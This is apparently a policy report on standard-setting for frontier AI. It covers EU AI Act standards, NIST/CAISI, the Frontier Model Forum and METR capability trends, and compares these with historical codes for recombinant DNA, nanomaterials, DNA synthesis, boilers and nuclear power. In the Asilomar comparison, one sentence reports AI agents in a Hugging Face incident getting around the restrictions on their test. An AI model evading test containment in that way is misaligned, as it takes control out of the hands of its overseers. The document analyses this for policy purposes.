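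Fixed dates were the better choice because, under the original proposal, companies with staff on the committee could have postponed their own duties by slowing the standards down. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory already suspected large technology companies of deliberate delay. They offered no proof, and the shortage of experts is enough to explain the delay. Even so, a legislature shouldn't give companies a reason to obstruct a committee their staff sit on.

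The Omnibus also shows that a government that relies on standards can lose control over when its rules take effect. Parliament and the Council had settled the main duties in 2024, but a private committee finished its work late, which helped to delay them by a year or more. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance.

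### Nothing yet for general-purpose models

None of the ten topics in the Commission's request concerns general-purpose models as such, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any other standards for them. It pointed developers to the EU Code of Practice instead. Only a harmonised standard creates the presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament briefing. EN 18286 is for providers of high-risk systems, so a frontier developer needs it only if it also sells such a system.

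If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the first took as long as EN 18286, that standard would take effect in mid-2030. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow companies to use interim documents to help show compliance, and let other standards organisations contribute. Including them might help most with frontier AI, because the people who test frontier models mostly work outside the traditional standards bodies.

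### NIST, CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum

In the US, private bodies write most standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, supports them with measurement science and guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is, like ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary process document. It groups its advice under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

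In 2025 NIST also began writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it gives to a standards body to finish. A working group often starts without a draft, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first one. If NIST writes the first draft, companies lose some of that advantage.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles NIST's work on frontier models and tests models that developers voluntarily submit. It has worked on guidance for limiting the misuse of powerful models, and in January 2026 it published draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. The benchmark guidance is closer to a measurement standard than most of what SC 42 has produced. It covers how to choose, run and report a test, but sets no pass mark.

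NIST can publish guidance without waiting for dozens of national bodies to vote, but it answers to whichever administration is in office. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused its mission more on innovation and national security. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. A committee with members from 30 countries is slower, but no single government could order such changes to its work.

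The Frontier Model Forum is faster still. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its technical reports cover how to assess dangerous capabilities, choose risk thresholds, design safeguards and use outside assessors. They serve as informal standards for frontier developers and are more relevant to frontier models than anything from JTC 21.

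These reports could also acquire some legal weight. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. When there are few formal standards, a developer could cite the Forum's reports, which its own staff may have helped to write. Coglianese's worry that businesses control the bodies that write their standards applies especially to the Forum, whose members are all companies. Unions and consumer groups have no seats, and it doesn't have to hold a public enquiry.

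### Three years of drafting and ten doublings

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years, which is time for ten doublings:

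36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings, and 2^10 = 1,024

In November 2026, the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. On this arithmetic, if a committee started a standard now, models could do tasks a thousand times longer by the time it was published. Those tasks would take about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

This comparison is loose. Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over three years. METR's early 2025 estimate of about seven months would give a 35-fold increase instead of a thousandfold one. The trend may also slow, and METR's tasks largely involve software. A thousandfold increase in task length doesn't make a model a thousand times more dangerous or a standard a thousand times less useful. Drafters can also update a text as they work on it.

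Even without the extrapolation, the recent past suggests that committees can't keep up if their standards depend on what models can currently do. METR's figure was about an hour in March 2025, a month before JTC 21's original deadline. By November 2026 it had risen to as much as 27 hours, though on a newer set of tasks, and JTC 21 had finished one of the standards the Commission requested.

Process standards mostly stay relevant as AI models improve. A requirement to test the model before release, record the results and name the person who approved it makes sense whether the model can work for an hour or for a year. A standard that named particular tests and pass marks would go out of date with the tests. Instead, the standard could require a suitable test, and a body that can act quickly, such as CAISI, could maintain a list of suitable tests.

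Process standards can still go out of date when the work changes. A rule that a person must review every change to important code is much harder to follow when AI writes most of the code, as it already does at Anthropic, than when people write it. Reviewers may approve changes they don't understand, and the records would still show that every change was reviewed. Similarly, a requirement to assess models before release does little for a model that is only used inside the company.

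### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources. It identified 143 people who were involved in the committee, according to themselves or their colleagues. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55% of the total. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23, and civil society for only 13.

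The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a survey of JTC 21's members, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that most participants came from industry.

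Neither count is reliable. The campaigners' list misses many of the more than 200 experts involved, and people who sell services have more reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. The survey counts only those who answered it, and its results are on a platform that outsiders can't use. How consultants are classified could explain most of the disagreement. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list had called themselves independent, industry's share would have been 38% instead of 55%. But some consultants represent clients they don't have to name, so it isn't clear that they should count as independent.

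Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and all turned out to have the same boss. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation heads are supposed to present the position their national body agreed. An official on one national committee said about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

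The usual argument for involving industry in writing standards is that it has the expertise. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build AI, and that companies are also the main users of the standards. It rejected extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

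This is a good reason to include companies, especially on a committee that is short of experts, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are. It is also a weaker reason for frontier AI than it sounds, because a committee can have many industry staff but few people who have trained or tested a frontier model. Corporate Europe Observatory found Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google among the large companies on JTC 21, but it names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

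The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence about influence than any headcount of committee members. Large companies had a head start, since a Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item, but they didn't get it accepted for the AI Act. The Commission's power to reject a standard seems to have mattered more than the balance of the committee. This suggests that a government can safely use an industry-heavy committee if it has enough technical staff to check the result, although the dispute took up more than a year.

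### What public-interest groups have achieved

Public-interest groups have gained substantive roles in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, which produces the newsletter and ran the membership survey. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

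It is hard to tell how much these groups have changed the standards, because the working papers are confidential and outsiders can't trace a clause to the person who proposed it. Participants from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, which may well be true, though they would probably say so even if it weren't.

Money is one limit on what the four official organisations can do. The EU gives them a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to batteries. ETUC's share is €366,000. One participant from a non-profit organisation said it took nine months to get access to the documents. The four organisations also have no automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees, where some of the texts originate. The emergency measures of 2025 may have made this worse, since a small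 group of already active experts is difficult for a newcomer to join.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court hadn't decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

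The Commission's distinction makes legal sense, but by the time a standard has legal effect, it is too late to influence it. The public enquiry helps because anyone can read a draft and object, but it doesn't show who wrote a clause or which alternatives the group rejected. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and clients would be an easy first step and wouldn't deprive the committee of any expertise.

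## Case histories: codes for research in genetics, nanotechnology and DNA synthesis

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took 41 months. In the 1970s, biologists went from a warning letter to working rules for their own research in 23 months, although nobody had measured the dangers. Rule-makers for nanotechnology and DNA synthesis also worked largely from guesses, whereas the people who wrote codes for boilers, electricity and nuclear power had more failures to learn from.

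Three selected cases can't show how often such codes work. The biologists' rules are famous partly because things went well, and codes that failed quietly tend to leave few records. It is also impossible to know how many accidents would have happened without the rules. But one case can refute a sweeping claim, such as that researchers never hold back voluntarily. A case can also show why people followed a rule, and it is then fairly easy to check whether the same reason exists in AI.

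### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and have a bacterium copy the result, which is called recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*. Some strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so DNA that turned out to be harmful might have spread.

In July 1974 eleven scientists, including some who had developed methods for recombining DNA, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research,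 to write guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" listed particular laboratory operations instead of trying to define dangerous biology. The list excluded combinations of antibiotic resistance that already existed in nature. A biologist could tell from the plan of an experiment whether it was on the list, which is what Schuett means by a practicable definition.

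According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the 1974 pause, although many had protested. By contrast, an open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months, and no leading developer announced that it would. The letter gave no way to measure power. The biologists were postponing their own experiments, whereas most of the letter's signatories had no frontier training runs to give up. Little money was at stake in 1974 because the new methods had no practical use yet.

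### Matching containment to the experiment

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk on a four-level scale.

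| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Lab coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | New combinations that shouldn't make an organism noticeably more harmful | Safety cabinets, restricted access, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Might create something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps particles in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
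| High | The possible damage is severe | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists wanted to postpone a few experiments altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Like a compute threshold, the 10-litre limit was an easily measured proxy for danger, and nobody thought the kind of danger changed at exactly that volume.

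The most useful idea at Asilomar was probably to use weakened bacteria. Air locks and gloves depend on people using them properly, but a strain that can't survive outside the laboratory is safer even when somebody is careless. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to reduce the hazard by many orders of magnitude, and said anyone relying on them had to test them first.

They described their levels as interim, to be revised "upward or downward" with experience, and suggested annual meetings to reassess the risks. They expected national bodies to turn the proposals into codes of practice.

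### Enforcement through grants

NIH published its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the NIH (1976) announcement, they applied from that day to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. After they took effect, NIH accepted public comments on a draft environmental impact statement until 18 October.

Although the Guidelines weren't a regulation, a university that broke them risked losing its grants, which for most biologists was a more serious threat than a fine. Local biosafety committees reviewed projects, and a national advisory committee of scientists and lay people handled difficult cases. The best-known penalty came in 1981, when NIH took away some of the funding of Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval.

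Other federal agencies soon adopted the Guidelines for research they paid for (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but privately funded research was still not covered. Congress considered several bills to cover companies but passed none. Most companies complied voluntarily, and many sent their plans to the national committee for approval. Eli Lilly, for example, had no legal duty to ask but sought permission to grow insulin-making bacteria in larger volumes than the Guidelines allowed. In 1980 NIH added a formal procedure for reviewing such plans, with protection for trade secrets.

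The extent of this compliance is hard to know because NIH had no power to inspect a company that never contacted it. Companies had reasons to cooperate, though. Their scientists mostly came from universities that followed the rules, a refusal would have looked bad in court after an accident, and Congress might have taken up the issue again.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff said NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it both funded most of the research and regulated it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He had a point, but the same arrangement gave NIH expert staff and a penalty that people feared, the loss of funding. A regulator that didn't fund research would have needed a new law to get either.

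### Cambridge writes its own law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first city to close the gap in the rules for private research. In the summer of 1976, residents objected to Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed NIH's two strictest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a citizens' review board.

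The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. The next month, Cambridge City Council made almost all of the board's recommendations law. The ordinance required institutions to prepare a manual of procedures, submit it to a city biohazards committee and train all laboratory staff, regardless of who funded the research.

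Not every local rule was sensible. When the council extended the ordinance in 1981, it required laboratories to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects. The review board's former chairman objected that some insects were impossible to eliminate and that laboratories used animals in experiments (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

The codified version, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), keeps its definition of recombinant DNA current by taking it from the guidelines it cites. Amendments to that definition need the health commissioner's approval, but they count as approved if the commissioner does nothing for sixty days. The ordinance therefore updates by default, unlike a federal regulation tied to one dated edition of a standard, and the city can still veto changes.

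Companies came to like the local rules. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who found that other towns copied Cambridge, first at the request of activists and populist mayors and later at the request of the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council and property developers. A company about to build a laboratory wants to know that the city won't ban its work next year. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, so we can't credit the ordinance with much of the industry's growth there, but it evidently didn't drive the industry away.

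### Relaxing the rules, and the comparison with AI

By 1978 scientists and officials had concluded that the original Guidelines were stricter than necessary. NIH revised them heavily that December and then about every three months for the next few years. It could move this fast because the Guidelines were conditions on grants, so no legislature or international committee had to vote on changes. NIH also funded experiments to measure the risks, which gave it evidence to act on.

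The relaxation of the Guidelines shows that a rule can start strict and loosen as evidence comes in. It also shows that the original fears were excessive. People sometimes cite it as proof that those fears were foolish, but nobody could have known they were excessive in 1974, before the later experiments. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove that the Guidelines prevented one. The case also doesn't show whether a rule that starts loose can be tightened as easily as a strict one can be loosened, which may matter more for AI.

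Some AI companies already match precautions to danger, as in the Asilomar approach. Anthropic modelled the levels in its safety framework loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, and other companies have made if-then commitments. But biologists choose a containment level before an experiment, based on its ingredients, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Unlike a weakened bacterium, an AI agent may also look for ways around its containment, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did when they got around the restrictions on their test.

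The larger difference is who funds the research. NIH and other agencies paid for most recombinant DNA research, so they could attach conditions to their grants. Frontier AI is paid for by investors and customers. Governments buy AI and could attach conditions to those contracts, but losing one customer would hurt a frontier developer much less than losing NIH funding would have hurt a biology department.

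### What counts as a nanomaterial

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of a few nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Very small particles can be stronger, more reactive or better at conducting electricity than larger pieces of the same substance. They may also be more harmful. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, describes a 2008 study in which long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice much like that from long asbestos fibres, while short ones didn't.

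Most definitions of nanomaterials use a size range of 1 to 100 nanometres. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) adopted this range while acknowledging, as the Commission's scientific advisers had, that there was "no scientific evidence" for the upper limit. The Commission defined nanomaterials by size alone, regardless of hazard, and included natural particles as well as manufactured ones.

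Real powders contain particles of many sizes, so the definition also needed a minimum share of small particles. Scientific advisers recommended 0.15% of the particles. The Commission thought this would cover far too many ordinary materials and chose 50%, though it allowed lawmakers to go as low as 1% where there was a particular concern.

The percentage refers to the number of particles, not their mass. A particle 1,000 nanometres across has the mass of a million particles 10 nanometres across, because mass grows with the cube of the diameter. A powder with equal numbers of each would count as a nanomaterial even though the small particles made up only about a millionth of its mass. This is reasonable if the small particles cause the harm, but the definition is expensive to apply because it requires counting particles too small to see with an ordinary microscope. The Commission warned that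 different measurement methods might give different results.

It therefore offered a proxy, the surface area of the particles divided by their volume. For a sphere this is easy to work out:

Surface ÷ volume = 6 ÷ diameter

Spherical particles 100 nanometres in diameter have a surface area of 60 square metres per cubic centimetre. In 2011, a material above that figure counted as a nanomaterial where a specific law allowed the test. A material with a lower figure could still be a nanomaterial.

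The European Commission planned to review the definition by December 2014 but did not finish until June 2022. Its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) explains the changes. The 50% threshold became fixed, which was the change that environmental and other non-governmental groups opposed most strongly. The Commission conceded that the figure was a convention, but argued that a single number would make laws simpler and more consistent. It added that lawmakers could still regulate materials below the threshold, as long as they didn't call them nanomaterials.

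The Commission also reversed how it uses its proxy. A material with a surface area below 6 square metres per cubic centimetre, which for spheres means a diameter above 1,000 nanometres, is now definitely not a nanomaterial, and a high figure no longer proves that it is one. This uses a rough measurement more carefully, because it rules out only the clear cases, with a tenfold margin for error, and leaves the others for proper testing. A regulator could similarly exempt ordinary models with low training compute, provided that it could still cover specialised models that a compute threshold would miss.

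Eleven years of work on defining nanomaterials did not produce a shared definition. The standards body ISO includes large objects with a nanoscale internal structure, but the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) excludes them. In June 2025 REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, still used the 2011 wording, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025). EU law on cosmetics has had a separate definition since 2009. BfR, Germany's risk-assessment institute, notes that the laws on food packaging, animal feed and crop pesticides have none.

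The confusion affected companies preparing to register carbon nanotubes under REACH. According to Hansen and colleagues, one group treated the tubes as a new substance and the other, which included Bayer, treated them as ordinary graphite. Companies that classed them as graphite could argue that existing safety data covered them.

Even so, the size range is a better legal definition than any available for AGI, because 100 nanometres will mean the same thing in 2040, when a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will probably be unremarkable.

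### Asking companies to report

While the experts argued about size, governments tried to find out what companies were making. Britain opened a voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006 and received 13 submissions in two years, 11 from industry and two from academics.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put more effort into its voluntary programme, which began in January 2008 after two and a half years of meetings and consultation. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology policy making* (2013), which summarises a survey by Claire Auplat, reports that the EPA expected 240 submissions from 180 companies, with 15 participants in a more demanding part of the programme that involved new safety tests. Hansen and colleagues put the final total at 31 organisations and call the British and American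 schemes "at best underwhelming".

The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) is unusually informative because it tries to estimate what the agency had missed. By December 2008 the EPA had reports on 123 materials. It compared an earlier set of these with a trade database and an inventory of consumer products, and concluded that companies hadn't reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The comparison was rough, because neither list was made for this purpose and the EPA had to guess whether a material was in commercial use from the number of versions on offer. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion that coverage was poor.

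The reports were also uneven in quality. Companies were fairly willing to describe their materials and how they used them, but few submissions contained toxicity data. Only four companies agreed to take part in testing, and EPA concluded that most were "not inclined to voluntarily test". The agency still considered the programme a success so far, mainly because officials had learned things they would not otherwise have learned within a year.

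Campaigners had expected this result. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) says that EPA had been advised to develop mandatory reporting rules at the same time, as a backstop, and to limit the basic programme to six months. EPA did neither. Companies therefore lost nothing by not reporting, and reporting gave officials a reason to look at their products. EDF campaigned for mandatory rules and so had an interest in judging the programme harshly, but EPA's own figures support its assessment.

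### A code nobody could fail

In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for research in nanoscience and nanotechnology. One of its seven general principles was that researchers should remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations. No inspector could check compliance with that principle, and researchers would hardly know how to begin following it. When the Commission asked the public how the code was working, it got 49 valid replies from 17 countries. By mid-2011 the Commission hadn't issued a new version.

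Auplat looked at several nanotechnology codes from this period, including one from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and thought that all had limited impact. The codes dealt more with management than with risks. They also set no standard of performance and included no way to check compliance, so nobody could measure whether they had worked. This lack of measurement is a good reason not to copy the codes, though it is only weak evidence that they failed.

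The chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) wrote a six-step method for assessing the risks of nanotechnology, which DuPont then made compulsory for its own nanotechnology work. A company can impose such a requirement on its staff without help from the state, but it can also drop the requirement at any time.

Governments then turned to mandatory reporting. EDF's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009) names France as the first, and Canada and California were also working on it. The Royal Society recommended it for Britain in *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food*. France's register opened in 2013 and received more than 3,400 declarations in its first year. Distributors must also declare and one company may file many times, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Britain's 13, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain. EPA's mandatory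 reporting rule took effect in August 2017, more than seven years after its voluntary programme ended.

Part of the delay arose because EPA had to show that a material might pose an unreasonable risk before it could demand safety tests, and it needed the tests to show that. Kwon and Casper describe the same circular problem in how AI law treats internal models.

A voluntary reporting scheme would probably get higher participation in frontier AI than EPA's did. EPA was looking for hundreds of companies, many of them small and unknown, while only a handful of well-known developers train frontier models, so a refusal to report would be easy to notice. But the companies that did take part in EPA's scheme mostly withheld information about hazards, and AI developers have the same reasons to say more about a model's uses than about its dangers.

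### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can now get DNA without having to cut it out of an organism, either by ordering a sequence from a company that makes it to specification or by making it themselves on a benchtop machine. A few of these sequences come from dangerous viruses and bacteria, so a company that fills every order without checking it might supply a terrorist.

In November 2009 five of the largest suppliers of synthetic genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a common screening protocol. Members compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens, check who the customer is and keep records. The protocol is narrower than a rule covering "dangerous research" and easier to apply, because it covers only the sale of one product. It also makes a few sellers responsible for screening, instead of many thousands of laboratories.

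The consortium said that its members had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary code, but the other 20% matters more than it would in most industries because a criminal needs only one supplier. Companies outside the consortium can also charge less because they avoid the cost of checking, so the code penalised the companies that followed it.

The US government supported screening with voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 White House framework would have made screening a condition of federal grants, but the Trump administration ordered a replacement in May 2025, just as the requirement was due to take effect.

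The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and should be complete by October 2027. One reason for the new rules is the fear that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by Wang, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

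Fifty years after the NIH Guidelines, the American government is again using grants to enforce a biosafety rule, and the rule again doesn't cover privately funded work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close the gap and that the legal text already exists. NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

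The gap may be smaller this time, because the policy works through sellers. A supplier that wants any federally funded customers has to build a screening system, and once it has one, it may find it simpler to screen every customer. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes this will happen, but he complains that some of the policy's key terms are vague. The same incentive could apply to foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would.

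The weak point is administration. The government gave much of the work to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, without enough money to do it. Endy says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and that its funding is uncertain.

Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, the European Commission proposed binding duties in its Biotech Act in December 2025, and Hopkins also discusses efforts in New Zealand. Hopkins reports that the industry supports legal requirements. That makes sense for companies that already pay for screening, since a law would make their competitors pay too. These companies might also lobby for a standard that suits their own systems, and Hopkins lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks.

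Getting from a protocol to full coverage will take some time. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This goal counts companies, while the consortium's figure counted capacity, so a few large members could account for most of the capacity while the share of suppliers that screen remained far below 80%.

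Monrad and colleagues also want public disclosures to leave criminals unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. This is sensible, but it rules out the usual way to enforce a voluntary code, which is to name the companies that ignore it. Someone with confidential access must check compliance instead. A similar conflict arises in AI, because a detailed public account of how a model's safeguards fail would help people who want to misuse it.

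The closest equivalent of a DNA supplier in AI is a company that rents out computing power. It could verify its customers and report very large training runs. But while a DNA company can compare an ordered sequence with those of known pathogens, a computing company can't tell from a request for 20,000 chips what the finished model will be able to do. The largest AI developers also increasingly run their own data centres, which lets them avoid a supplier's checks, as a laboratory with its own synthesis machine can.

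## Case histories: industrial safety codes in boilers, nuclear power and electricity

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who wrote their rules before anyone had been hurt, American boiler makers, nuclear utilities and power companies acted only after explosions, a meltdown and blackouts. Engineers drafted most of the rules in all three industries, so these cases help to show what makes companies obey a code written within their own industry.

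### Boilers

A steam boiler can burst if its metal is too thin, its joints are weak or its owner lets it corrode. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions. *Steam*, a book by the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, lists 198 explosions in 1887, with 652 people killed or badly hurt, and says many more probably went unrecorded.

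Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection in 1869. It said that most states seemed to have some provision for supervising boilers, but that this amounted to almost nothing in practice. Yet *Engineering History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), says that no state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century. Both could be right if the laws mentioned inspection but never specified how strong a boiler had to be. Insurers inspected the boilers they covered, but owners could avoid these inspections by going without insurance.

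On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME notes that almost all earlier explosions had received little attention outside their own area. Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules in 1907, and Ohio followed in 1911. The prospect of different rules in every state gave manufacturers a commercial reason to want a single code. ASME's volunteers, who included manufacturers and users, wrote a 114-page code, dated 1914 and published in 1915.

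The core of the code was arithmetic. To find the highest pressure at which an owner could run a boiler, an inspector used this formula:

Maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of the solid plate. New boilers needed a safety factor of 5, so in theory they would burst only at five times their permitted pressure. A half-inch shell with a 30-inch radius, made from steel that could bear 55,000 pounds per square inch and with a joint efficiency of 80%, could run at up to about 147 pounds per square inch. Two inspectors who measured the same boiler would get nearly the same answer, without needing to trust the manufacturer or know much about its business.

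The code had no legal force until states and cities adopted it, which they did one at a time. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes some of the opposition, including railroad managers who wanted different inspection requirements for their own boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing, accused ASME of propaganda for state control of boiler design and of trying to sabotage his company. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities formed a National Board so that they would accept one another's inspections. Insurance company staff carried out many of the legally required inspections, so an owner with a bad boiler risked losing both the insurance and the right to run it.

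Boilers kill far fewer people now. The National Board counted 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels in the ten years to 2001, or about 13 a year, which is roughly a hundredth of the 1880 rate per person. Not all of this fall was due to the code. Steel improved, automatic controls replaced inattentive firemen, and electric motors replaced steam engines in the sawmills and workshops where many boilers had exploded. The two counts also cover different equipment and are more than a century apart. The code probably helped a good deal, because it dealt directly with weak shells and seams, but we can't tell how much from these figures. A comparison between states that adopted it early and late would be better evidence.

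### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One of its leaders later told the NRC that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

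The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the first detailed account of how the nuclear industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He considered the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". After it, they realized that the public would judge the whole industry by its worst plant. The head of one large utility said in the NRC's *Annual Briefing on the State of the Nuclear Industry* (1988) that "we are all held hostage to the performance of any one plant".

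After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a US government commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO worked at the time. It inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. They avoided checklists because INPO didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

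INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. The public never saw the grades, but once a year INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and revealed them all. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards INPO announced only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

A bad grade also cost money. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants. NEIL could see the grades and charged less for well-run sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove to NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever tried. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant causes more harm to the public than that plant's insurance covers. As Reddy points out, this gives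 each owner a financial reason to watch the others.

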